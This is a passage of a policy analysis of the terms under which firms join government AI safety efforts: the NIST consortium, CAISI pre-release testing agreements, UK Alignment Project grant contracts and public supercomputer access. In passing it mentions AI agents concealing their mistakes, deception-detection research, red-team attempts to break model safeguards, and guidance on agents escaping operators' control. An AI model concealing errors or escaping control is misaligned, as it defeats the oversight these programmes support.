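There is very little evidence that joining the NIST consortium leads firms to take part in safety research. The 2023 FAQs promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that NIST had not publicly shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much OpenAI, for example, took part.

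The missing records do not show that firms held back, because NIST may have asked them for very little, particularly after the change of administration in January 2025. NIST wrote in its July 2026 *AI Consortium FAQs* that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August, which suggests that they had slowed or stopped, leaving members little opportunity to contribute.

Some organisations made more specific commitments outside the consortium. NIST's March slides (2026) list METR and RAND, which both study AI risks, and the data company Scale AI among the partners with their own CRADAs or data agreements. According to the slides, this group of agreements gave CAISI access to private benchmarks and proprietary data. The same list ends with the consortium's "290+ organizations", and the slides don't separate what came through the consortium from what came through individual deals.

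Outsiders can identify what the partner contributes in one individual deal. ExecutiveGov reported that OpenMined, which makes privacy software, signed a research agreement with CAISI covering the use of its program PySyft. PySyft lets researchers analyse private data without seeing or copying it. If it works well enough for testing AI models, it could make other firms more willing to take part, because a developer could answer an evaluator's questions without handing over the underlying data. This would reduce *L* in the formula without changing the contract.

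### The revised terms of 2026

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and called for new members. The consortium would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of US-made AI. It would have six task groups, including one to draft testing standards for submission to private standards bodies, one to write templates for documenting models and data, and one to restart earlier work on chemical and biological security.

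The formal notice from NIST (2026) requires applicants to describe the expertise and the products, data or models they would bring. NIST planned to select members first come, first served from those that sent complete letters. This favours firms that apply quickly, although the programme might gain more by waiting for a firm with rare expertise.

Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST asked them to sign an amendment. The July FAQs describe conditions on people and publicity:

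- Every person who contributes must appear by name in the organisation's CRADA, even someone who helps informally or temporarily. New team members cannot start until NIST has returned a signed amendment that names them.
- Members may describe the consortium publicly only in a short paragraph that NIST has written. They can repost NIST's own announcements.
- An organisation planning an outside article, such as an op-ed, sends NIST the draft for clearance.

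NIST also screens every applicant. The naming rule is a minor inconvenience for frontier developers because it stops their engineers from joining a discussion at short notice. The publicity rule burdens advocacy groups more, since much of their work is public comment. It also makes membership less useful to a company that joined in order to advertise its membership.

The naming rule could produce better evidence, because NIST now has a record of who is supposed to do the work at each member organisation. If NIST published even just the number of people each member had named, outsiders could begin to tell which members are active. The publicity rule makes this harder, because members can no longer announce what they have contributed.

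Membership seems to have fallen sharply since the amendment. NIST counted more than 280 members in May 2026 and listed about 190 in October. Only about 130 of the roughly 220 founding members are on the October list. The missing members include the software company Databricks, the chip maker AMD, Bank of America, the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center, and Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon remain.

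The new conditions could explain why membership fell by a third after the terms changed, but so could several other factors. NIST changed the consortium's purpose at the same time, and some members may have lost interest in a group that had no concrete results to show. NIST sent the amendment only to members with active CRADAs, so some agreements had probably lapsed already. The October list may also omit organisations whose lawyers are still reviewing the amendment. Some founding members will have merged or closed.

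The mix of missing members doesn't show whether the publicity rule was the main reason they left. If it were, advocacy groups should have left at a much higher rate than banks and chip makers, but many companies are missing too, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, is still a member. Every member received the new terms at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. NIST could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many members declined to sign and the reasons they gave.

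The firms whose expertise AI safety research most needs stayed in the consortium, but staying was easy because membership still did not require them to open their models.

### The agreements to test unreleased models

The 2023 CRADA left national-security testing to separate agreements. NIST announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They covered research on models' capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks, according to SoS-VO's *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk identified the renegotiated agreements as those with OpenAI and Anthropic.

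The March slides and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* give the best public description of what the government receives. Developers give CAISI access to models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed. They also waive their terms of service so that testers can try to break the safeguards that remain. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and testing can happen in classified settings.

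CAISI shares the results with developers confidentially. The contrast with the consortium is considerable:

| | Consortium | Testing agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | One template for all members | Separate agreements, texts largely unpublished |
| What a developer brings | Whatever it chooses | Access to models, often with fewer safeguards |
| Results | Joint publication after 30 days | Confidential sharing |
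| Inventions | Public domain | Not known |
| Size | About 190 listed members | Five announced developers |

The slides call the agreements memoranda of understanding, which usually record the parties' intentions without creating legally enforceable duties. If that is true here, a developer that disliked how CAISI behaved could probably stop cooperating without penalty, so joining would be less risky than signing a binding contract. The slides mention three memoranda in an entry that also names AISI and a US purchasing agency, so it is unclear whether all three were with developers.

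The pattern fits the idea that firms accept severe terms when they have little at stake but want confidentiality as the stakes rise. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft take part in both arrangements. But the government may have proposed the confidentiality itself, because publishing how to get biological-weapons advice out of a model could help an attacker.

Because the texts are largely unpublished, the public also does not know:

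- who owns a testing method or safeguard that the two sides develop together;
- how long CAISI may keep a model or its test results, and which agencies may see them;
- whether a developer can refuse a particular test;
- what CAISI may do if it finds a serious danger shortly before a release;
- what changed in the renegotiation.

Without those terms, a researcher can tell that developers took part but not which conditions they accepted, rejected or bargained away. The five agreements are therefore poor evidence that softer terms attracted any developer, or that developers will accept intrusive testing on whatever terms the government offers.

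### What the testing achieved and what developers gained

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The tests of unreleased models are much stronger evidence of participation than a member list, because only the developers could give the testers access. If all 40 evaluations took place after the first agreements, CAISI averaged about two a month.

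NIST has not broken the figure down by developer or by how much access each gave. One firm might account for half of the evaluations. A test run a week before release counts the same as one that begins months earlier, when the developer still has time to change the model. The figure does not measure how often developers changed anything as a result of a test.

Developers are not taking part for money, since NIST mentions no payment and CAISI has little money to offer. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cited expertise as the reason in a statement published in Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI's statement was about the institute's role in defining US leadership in responsible AI.

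Clark's reason is plausible. CAISI chairs a group of specialists from several agencies, including the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence. These specialists know things about weapons and cyberattacks that a company cannot legally find out, so a developer needs help from people like them to check whether its model reveals nuclear secrets.

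Developers also had political reasons to sign. California's legislature was about to vote on an AI safety bill when the first agreements became public, and a company that wanted to avoid state regulation could point to federal testing as an alternative. CAISI is also the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI, so a developer that refuses to work with it risks losing goodwill. The agreements are separate from government purchases of AI, which have their own conditions on use.

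Consortium membership is a poor guide to whether a developer has agreed to testing. Meta and Amazon are members but are not among the five developers with announced testing agreements. They may have refused access to their models, CAISI may not have asked, or talks may have been under way. xAI was not a founding member of the consortium but signed a testing agreement in 2026.

### Changes since May 2026

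An executive order of June 2026 added a second, voluntary testing route, which covers models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process, national-security agencies create a classified benchmark, and the NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to selected "trusted partners".

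Delaying a model's release for government testing could cost a developer far more than any term in the consortium's CRADA. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue averaged about $3.3 billion a month. If a new model would raise its sales by 3%, releasing it 30 days late would cost the company about $100 million in revenue. The delay would cost nothing if the company would have spent those 30 days on its own tests anyway, so the cost depends on how early the government gets access.

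A developer also has to judge this route without published rules. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration had finished the framework by 3 August but had not disclosed the document, the test measures or a start date. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), though developers may have seen it privately. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. A company might reasonably worry that it would have no independent way to challenge an error.

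In September the White House also got six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, to sign a voluntary accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that they agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee, and that the accord adds no regulatory requirements. Private auditors could take over some of CAISI's work. They would be less useful for tests that depend on classified knowledge, and a company that hires its own auditor has more control over what the auditor sees.

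CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has become a less predictable partner. It has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and no permanent head, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). One director lasted days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Because the centre has so few resources, its staffing may limit how many models it tests more than developers' willingness to take part does.

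The centre has also stopped publishing its safety test reports on particular AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August. It still issues general advice. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes guidance from October, written with two other agencies, on preventing and handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' control. But without the test reports, the public is even less likely to learn what developers contribute.

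OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company that found government testing burdensome would probably not do this unless it expected something stricter instead.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politics will influence the findings, while others hope the centre will gain prominence and money. The change affects who may learn about weaknesses in a developer's unreleased model and what they might do with the information, so a company that agreed in 2024 to testing by a technical agency may now judge the risk differently.

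A Senate bill printed in March 2026, S. 3952, would write the centre into the law that governs NIST (U.S. Senate, 2026). That would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre or change its purpose. Developers could then better predict whom they would be dealing with in five years, though not what the testing agreements would require of them.

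## The grant terms of the UK Alignment Project

The US testing agreements are largely unpublished, but the UK government has published the contract for the Alignment Project, its fund for research on making advanced AI systems act as people intend. A company could read the terms before deciding whether to apply. Some terms would concern its lawyers, especially a licence that may cover work the grant did not fund. The larger obstacle is that AISI designed the grants for non-commercial research and pointed companies towards venture capital instead.

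### The first round

AISI launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

By February 2026, when the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the winners, new backers had brought total funding to £27 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, 101 shortlisted proposals and 60 awards. Fewer than one application in 13 succeeded. If the whole £27 million goes to those 60 projects, the average award is about £450,000.

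The money comes from a coalition of governments, charities and companies, and each funder can set its own terms. For example, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects will receive up to $165,000 a year under a Canadian research programme. The published contract covers only projects that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent ministry, pays for. AISI's announcement does not give the number of winners who signed it.

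### What the licence covers

Under DSIT's model agreement, the recipient keeps ownership of its results and gives the department a free, irrevocable, worldwide licence to use them. The department can pass the licence on to others. The stated purpose is "supporting other projects", but the agreement does not define "project". It defines "use" to include selling the results and any products that incorporate them.

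This is broader than the Bayh-Dole licence, which covers only government use and so leaves a US firm its commercial customers. Under the UK wording, officials could arguably give a firm's results to a rival for free to support the rival's project. They probably intended something more modest, such as letting next year's grant holders build on this year's software without asking permission, but a firm would have to trust them not to go further.

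The licence applies to "IPR Material", which the agreement defines as all material that the recipient or its representatives produce during the funding period. The definition does not mention the funded project. Representatives include all authorised employees, so if two engineers at a 40-person company work on the grant, the definition also covers whatever the other 38 produce during that period.

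A separate definition appears to protect that other work. "Background IPRs" are rights in anything that a party owned before the grant began, or developed during it "but not in connection with the Funded Activities". Under the agreement, the owner keeps these rights.

The recipient owns the material under both definitions, but the definitions conflict over the licence. A product that the other 38 employees build during the grant is background under one definition and IPR Material under the other. The licence covers "all the IPR Material and the intellectual property therein", with no exception for background rights, and the recipient can own the product and still have licensed it to someone else.

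| Material | Who owns it | Licensed on a literal reading? | Licensed on a narrow reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of the funded project | Recipient | Yes | Yes |
| Older code kept out of the project | Recipient | No | No |
| Older code built into a funded result | Recipient | Probably | Unclear |
| Unrelated product made during the grant | Recipient | Yes | No |

There is a good case for the narrow reading. Defining background rights would achieve little if the licence covered them anyway, and a court would read the agreement as a whole. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a guide for applicants, describes the licence as covering intellectual property "developed using the fund", which suggests AISI never meant to claim a company's unrelated products. However, the guide is not part of the contract.

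The grant terms are more likely the result of careless drafting than of an attempt to acquire firms' technology. The published agreement has several cross-references to a "paragraph 0" that does not exist, and it still includes a margin note in which an official asks whether a clause needs changing.

The practical danger is also smaller than the literal wording suggests. No clause requires a company to hand over the source code of unrelated products, and a licence to use software is of little use without a copy. The funding period is often short. AISI recommended four to six months for projects that it funds directly, although the ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research institute, announced a two-year award from DSIT.

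A start-up could lose money over the wording even if nobody ever used the licence. Investors and buyers check whether a company has already given away rights in its technology, and they would notice an irrevocable licence with unclear limits. A frontier developer could lose much more, because "all material" produced over six months might include a new model. A court is unlikely to decide that a £1 million grant gave the government a licence to that model, but the developer's lawyers would have little reason to accept even a small chance of it. Drug companies had a similar worry about NIH's 1962 screening agreement.

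DSIT could remove most of the risk by limiting IPR Material to material the recipient produces for the funded project, but an applicant could not insist on this change. The guide describes the terms as "typically not negotiable", and the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* calls the DSIT agreement "standard and not subject to negotiation". A company could instead protect itself by applying through a subsidiary that employs only the project's staff, much as some defence contractors isolated their government work in the 1960s.

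### Cash flow, reports and takeovers

The remaining terms mostly affect *C*, the cost of compliance in the formula for a firm's decision.

DSIT pays grants in arrears, within 30 days of approving a claim. A recipient must complete and pay for each month's work, then submit a claim by the tenth working day of the next month. A company that spends £500,000 evenly over six months and claims on the last permitted day would receive its first payment about two and a half months into the project, if DSIT approves the claim at once but takes the full 30 days to pay. By then the company would have spent roughly £210,000 of its own money. A university can easily absorb that, but a start-up with four months of cash may not be able to. AISI may make one advance payment in exceptional circumstances.

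DSIT also reviews the grant and expects a performance report every month. An independent auditor must confirm how the recipient spent the money, and officials can audit the recipient for up to seven years after the agreement ends. This work is routine for a university with a grants office, but at a five-person company the founder or lead researcher would probably do it.

Several other clauses concern money and control:

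- The recipient indemnifies the department against losses arising from the project, with no stated limit. The department limits its own liability to paying the grant.
- DSIT can refuse to let the recipient accept other outside funding for the same project.
- It can also change the funded work, or the amount of the grant, by giving reasonable written notice.
- Either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice, but the licence is irrevocable.

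The recipient must tell DSIT about any change of control, such as a merger or a sale of more than half of its voting shares. The change counts as a default only if DSIT reasonably believes that it would seriously harm or alter the project, make the new owner ineligible for the grant, or raise national security concerns. DSIT could then demand all its money back. An ordinary investment round, in which founders sell perhaps a fifth of the company, would not trigger the clause. A takeover by a foreign AI developer might trigger it, and many start-up founders hope for such a sale. However, the most the company could lose directly under the clause is the grant, and the risk would be brief for a six-month project.

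The confidentiality terms are less balanced, because the recipient must protect DSIT's confidential information but DSIT has no equally general duty in return. DSIT can share the recipient's information with other departments and contractors if it obtains suitable confidentiality undertakings. It also decides, "in its absolute discretion", whether information is exempt from release under freedom-of-information law. A company studying how to break a model's safeguards would want to settle these points before sending its first monthly report.

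### Why companies have trouble qualifying

A firm that can accept all of these terms may still not qualify for the money. Subsidy control law limits how far a government can favour particular businesses with public money. To comply, DSIT makes it "a fundamental condition" that the funded activities are not economic activities. It describes the research it funds as non-commercial and forbids recipients to use the grant to subsidise their other work.

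The AI Security Institute defines economic activity as offering goods or services on a market. A university doing fundamental research without commercial sales falls outside this definition, but a research body that sells AI models may be an "enterprise" under the Subsidy Control Act 2022. An enterprise may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three financial years. The average Alignment Project award is about £450,000, which is above that limit.

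The £315,000 figure is the ceiling for "minimal financial assistance", the Act's simplified route for small awards. A public body can give a company more if it first assesses the subsidy against a set of legal principles. AISI's guide does not mention this alternative. The assessment takes time and can lead to legal challenges, so a small team handling 800 applications had understandable reasons to avoid it. But AISI's choice of route, and not the law alone, kept companies from larger grants.

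The documents also differ in that AISI's guide tests whether the *organisation* sells anything, whereas the contract tests whether the *funded activity* is economic. If a company that sells monitoring software ran a separate research project, published everything and sold nothing from it, the project might satisfy the contract, but the company would still count as an enterprise under the guide.

Safety research is hardest to separate from commercial work when it is also useful to customers. If a company studies how AI agents conceal their mistakes and uses the findings to improve its monitoring software, it is unclear whether the grant has subsidised the software. The contract helps the company by letting both sides use know-how from the project in their normal business. But under the guide, each funder decides whether a recipient may commercialise its results.

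The AI Security Institute (AISI) was more welcoming in its public descriptions of who could apply. *How to apply* invites researchers at any "start-up". *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* confirms that university spin-offs are eligible and accepts "relevant" for-profit organisations, but warns that for-profits will face additional terms from the funders. AISI explained these terms only in its answers to questions from a webinar, which it added to the guidance in August 2025. Non-profits receive grants, while for-profits may receive venture capital in exchange for equity, a share in the company.

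### A start-up seeking £500,000

A hypothetical company sells software for monitoring AI agents. It has never received public money, and it wants £500,000 for six months of research on detecting deception. It has three possible routes.

| | Full grant for non-economic research | Small award to an enterprise | Venture capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money available | £500,000 | £315,000 | £500,000 |
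| Shortfall | None | £185,000 | None |
| Equity given up | None | None | 10%, if investors value the company at £5 million after investing |
| Timing of payment | Monthly, in arrears | Probably the same | Usually at the start |
| Government licence | Yes | Probably | Not under DSIT's agreement |
| Main difficulty | Proving that the research is non-commercial | Finding the other £185,000 | Persuading an investor that the research will pay |

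DSIT's model agreement requires the funded work to be non-economic, but the £315,000 limit exists for economic activity. A company that relied on the limit might therefore need a contract that AISI has not published.

To compare the grant with venture capital, suppose the founders see a 10% chance of selling the company for £20 million and expect nothing otherwise. The expected sale value is £2 million, so giving an investor a 10% stake costs the existing owners £200,000 on average. The grant's paperwork costs £40,000, as in the earlier start-up example. The grant is therefore cheaper unless its licence and other conditions lower the expected sale value by more than £160,000, or 8%.

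A founder could reasonably put the damage from the licence at 8% if the research were the company's main product, but that figure would look far too high for a side project. Founders who could choose freely would therefore often prefer the grant, even with DSIT's licence, but most of the companies that AISI sent to investors did not have that choice.

Venture capital has advantages for some firms. The money usually arrives before the company spends it, investors can offer advice and contacts, and private investment avoids the subsidy question. But investors need a return, so they will be much more interested in a monitoring tool that banks might buy than in a proof that a training method is safe, particularly if the company plans to publish the proof. Public money is supposed to support company projects with low commercial value and high scientific value, but such projects fit badly into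 a scheme that offers companies mainly equity.

It is also unclear how much the equity route was used in the first round. AISI's February 2026 announcement describes 60 grants and mentions no equity investments.

### Companies among the winners

None of the three winners that AISI described was a company. One was LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop AI systems that are safe by design. Economists at Yale and MIT led the second project, and researchers at Stanford led the third. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more Stanford projects. These examples don't show what share of the awards went to companies, because AISI picked its three to illustrate the range of subjects and universities tend to publicise their grants.

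Even a full count of the companies on AISI's list of awards would not show whether the terms deterred anyone. The list omits companies that gave up after reading the agreement, but it also omits those that were ineligible or applied with weak proposals.

Competition was so strong that it would mean little if no companies won grants. If 20 companies applied and each had the same chance as everyone else, about 7.5%, one or two would be expected to win, but there would still be about a one-in-five chance that none did.

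Companies can also contribute without being grant recipients. AISI allowed joint applications as long as the lead applicant's organisation was eligible, and only that organisation signs the agreement. A university could therefore win the grant and bring in a company's engineers as collaborators, and the company would not appear in a list of lead organisations. The company would avoid the monthly reports and the uncapped indemnity. It would still have to check its contract with the university, because the definition of IPR Material includes work by a recipient's consultants.

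AISI could answer most of the question from its own files. It asked applicants to state what type of organisation they were, so it could publish the numbers of applications, shortlisted proposals and awards separately for companies and non-profits. The number of successful applicants that declined to sign the agreement would be even more useful, especially with their reasons. These figures would still leave out companies that read the agreement and never applied.

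### Frontier developers as funders

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, joined the Alignment Project as funders. None of the conditions described so far apply to funders. They do not have to license their inventions to DSIT, open their accounts to DSIT's auditors or prove that their research is non-commercial. They may score applications by their own criteria and set terms for the projects they pay for.

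OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. In return, it can learn from the research it supports and gains some goodwill with a government that tests its models.

OpenAI gives a different reason for the grant. It says nobody yet knows which approaches to alignment will last, so the field needs "uncorrelated work" by outsiders. This argument is sensible because researchers at one company tend to share assumptions and may overlook the same mistake. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, described the money as complementing the company's internal alignment work.

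That internal work stays outside the programme, and donating cash alone does not count as participation. Amazon's donated computing time is more practical, but it doesn't help researchers understand how a frontier model was trained. A Stanford researcher studying training methods may have more funding because of OpenAI but still lack its engineers' knowledge.

The grant terms probably don't explain why these four companies became funders. A company with billions in revenue has little reason to fill in monthly reports for £1 million, however generous the licence, and the subsidy rules would probably have excluded it anyway. Developers also pay for outside safety research when no government is involved. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include leading developers. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total.

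### Other UK grants for AI safety

Companies have less to decide about AISI's other grant schemes. Two of these have clear eligibility rules, and the larger, the Challenge Fund, does not accept companies. It opened in March 2025 with £5 million and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. According to the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*, only researchers at academic institutions and non-profits can apply. Subsidy law alone does not explain this rule, because a company with no earlier grants could receive £200,000 without exceeding the £315,000 limit.

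The Challenge Fund also asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". A frontier developer would struggle to meet that test even if it were eligible, because it can easily pay for a £200,000 project itself.

Successful applicants must report on their progress and spending and attend regular meetings with AISI. The government's two descriptions of the payment terms differ. According to the fund's entry on the government grants website, payment comes at the end of the project, once AISI has approved a final report, though earlier instalments are possible. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* states that payments are made monthly in arrears. The difference could decide whether a small charity can afford to take part. With monthly payments, it might have to cover one or two months of costs in advance, but with a single payment at the end, it might have to cover the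 whole £200,000.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) first scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, funded research on how AI could disrupt services such as hospitals and electricity grids. AISI ran the scheme, which has now closed, with UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder. AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds ambitious research, has gone further towards commercial use. Its Safeguarded AI programme aims to demonstrate AI tools that reliably outperform existing operations in areas such as balancing an electricity grid or running clinical trials. ARIA wants at least one demonstration in a field where full use of the technology could be worth billions of pounds, which would be hard to achieve without companies.

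ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists smaller awards in a related field. The recipients include universities, non-profits and Galois, a US company that builds tools for checking software, so a British public body can fund a company's AI safety research. The list does not show which conditions Galois accepted, or whether ARIA kept the award small enough to avoid a full subsidy assessment.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) seems to be moving towards universities. In February 2026 the government expected a second round of the Alignment Project to open that summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely and promised further "academic grant programs" instead. If companies cannot apply to those programmes, improving the licence's wording will not get them to take part.

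## Conditions on free public computing time

A company that cannot get a safety grant may still be able to get time on a public computer. Training or testing a large AI model takes many graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation. One GPU running for an hour is a GPU-hour. Several governments give this time free to researchers who publish their results. A firm that wants to keep its results secret usually has to pay the full cost, and some public machines are closed to commercial work even if the firm pays.

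This exchange makes secrecy easier to price than most conditions, because a firm that wants confidential computing time can ask for a quote.

### The US Energy Department's two agreements

The Department of Energy opens its supercomputers, nanoscience centres and other expensive equipment to outside users under two standard contracts, one for users who publish and one for users who pay. Two department waivers, both titled *Class Waiver of the Government's Domestic and Foreign Patent Rights*, set their respective terms.

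The department uses the word "waiver" because older laws normally give it title to inventions from almost any research arrangement, even if it pays the user nothing. The department gives up that right in both documents. The Bayh-Dole Act does not apply here because it covers only funded research, so the department had considerable freedom to choose its conditions.

| | Open work | Confidential work |
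|---|---|---|
| Price of using the facility | Free | Full cost |
| Laboratory scientists | May collaborate | May only operate the equipment |
| Title to the user's inventions | User may keep it | User may keep it |
| Government licence | Yes | No |
| March-in rights | Yes | No |
| Preference for US industry | Yes | No |
| Data | Government has unlimited rights and expects to make it public | User may mark it as proprietary |
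| User's liability | Its own negligence | Everything except negligence by the government or laboratory |

A paying firm therefore gets secrecy and also avoids the government licence and march-in rights, but it loses the chance to work with the laboratory's scientists.

The department explained that it could ask for so little because paying users rarely invent anything on its equipment. They mostly analyse a material or confirm research they have already done elsewhere. That reasoning suits a microscope better than a supercomputer, because an AI firm that trains a model on a public machine creates the valuable product there.

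For such a firm, the data clause in the open agreement may matter more than the patent clause. The data clause gives the government unlimited rights in technical data that the user first produces in the project or specifically uses for it. The data produced might include a trained model, and the data used might include an evaluation company's private test questions. The user must hand over data only if the statement of work lists it, the laboratory needs it for the work, or it concerns the health and safety of staff. A firm can therefore reduce the risk by drafting the statement of work carefully.

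Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee allows users to bring proprietary data and software into an open project as long as all the output is public, according to its *User Agreements*. An evaluation company would still want this confirmed in writing, since its test questions lose their value once developers can train models on them.

Users who pay to keep their work confidential must still give the department a report on the research and results, though they can leave out proprietary details. The *Proprietary User Agreement* (2016), the standard form for confidential work at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California, also makes the project's title and scope public, so a rival could learn what a firm was studying but not what it found. A variant, NERSC's *ALCC Proprietary User Agreement* (2016), covers confidential work that the user and the government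 fund together, so some firms may have paid only part of the cost of keeping their work confidential.

Firms have little room to negotiate. The department designed the open agreement to avoid the delays of a CRADA, in which the two sides may have to negotiate over background intellectual property. According to the form for paying users, substantive changes need official approval and will probably delay access.

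The two agreements resemble the pair of grants that Gans and Murray proposed, because applicants sort themselves by how much they value secrecy. But they fit safety research badly when a firm wants to withhold details because they are dangerous, such as how to strip the safeguards from a widely used model. The open agreement is for users who intend to publish and whose data needs no protection, so the firm might have to pay as much to withhold those details as it would to protect a trade secret.

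### Getting time on a supercomputer

The department's largest machines have their own allocation programme, INCITE, with its own patent waiver, so the two general agreements are only a guide to the terms there. INCITE allocates up to 60% of the time on two supercomputers, Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory and Frontier at Oak Ridge. The basic exchange is the same as in the general agreements. INCITE charges nothing for non-proprietary projects and expects their users to publish in peer-reviewed journals, while proprietary projects pay the full cost.

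Companies from any country can apply, but the programme suits few small companies. For 2026, INCITE (2024) expected to award 500,000 to 2 million node-hours per project on each machine. A node is one of the many linked computers that make up the machine. Most projects have to run jobs across at least a fifth of the machine. Only a quarter to a third of new proposals succeed, and applicants must already have the money to pay their staff. Applications close in late June for time that starts the following January, so a firm that thinks of a project in July has to wait about 18 months.

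A small firm has a better chance of getting some of the 10% of time that the directors of the two computing centres allocate throughout the year. The directors use this time to support the centres' strategic goals and to help researchers prepare for INCITE. An AI evaluation company would have to persuade them that its work had strategic value.

The reporting duties are lighter than the monthly reports the UK Alignment Project requires. OLCF's *PI Agreement* (2024), the contract that project leaders sign at Oak Ridge's computing centre, requires quarterly reports from INCITE projects and a final report from discretionary ones, plus any others the centre requests. A 2021 copy of OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?* shows that firms once had a heavier duty, because only industrial users of discretionary time had to report every quarter.

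Some firms accept these terms. *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025) lists several that received their first projects on Frontier through the discretionary route. None of them was working on AI safety. Atomic Canyon, a start-up, was developing an AI model to search millions of documents from the US nuclear regulator. Lockheed Martin was leading a study of airflow into aircraft engines and planned to share the results through a professional society.

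Another of their examples suggests why a manufacturer can lose little by publishing results. The aerospace company RTX worked with an Oak Ridge scientist who simulated a new titanium alloy, and the research team estimated that the alloy could halve machining costs of $273 million a year. Rivals can read about the simulation, but RTX still has its factories and its knowledge of how to make the parts, whereas an AI safety company often has only the finding to sell.

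These examples don't show how much of the machines' time goes to industry, or how often firms pay for secrecy. Molecular Foundry, a department-funded nanoscience centre in California, reports that nearly all its user projects use the free, open option. Most users of such a centre are probably academics who would publish anyway, so this reveals little about companies.

### Public computers for AI research

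The US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The pilot combines government computers with resources that companies donate. Microsoft pledged $20 million in computing credits, Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered access to their models. Applicants are mainly US universities and non-profits, although small companies with federal research grants can also apply. The first call for projects gave priority to safe and trustworthy AI. Like the companies that fund the Alignment Project, the donors help safety research without exposing much of their own work.

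The European Union designed its AI Factories, which combine supercomputers with technical advice, largely for start-ups and small firms. When it opened them to applicants in 2025, it offered companies free computing time through three routes: about 5,000 GPU-hours for beginners, up to 50,000 for more experienced users, and larger amounts for projects that could justify them.

EU state-aid law restricts how far member states can favour particular companies with public resources, including free computing time. A general exemption lets a member state give one company up to €300,000 over three years without seeking approval. At an assumed €3 per GPU-hour, this would cover 100,000 GPU-hours. Awards from the EU's own share of computing time may not count towards the limit, because the rules apply to aid from member states.

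Britain has taken a stricter approach with Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that is part of the UK AI Research Resource. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* reproduces parts of the public grant that paid for the machine. The first purpose it lists is AI safety research. Whoever produces a result on the machine owns that result, unless the parties agree otherwise, and the government takes no licence like the one in the Alignment Project. But users must share their useful results with the public, and they may not do research for "private or commercial consumption or gain".

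The grant terms list universities, non-profit research organisations and public bodies as the intended users. They include no option to pay for computing time for confidential work. A company might take part through a university, but it could not keep the results for itself.

Some of the other terms require the University of Bristol, which holds the grant, to carry out due diligence on partners, give notice of changes in ownership, and provide information on results for up to seven years after the grant ends. These terms would worry a start-up that read them quickly, but the duties fall on the university, and the definition of the funded project excludes users' own research. A start-up that sold shares while using the machine would not have to notify the funder under the ownership clause, though it might still have to send the university information for its reports.

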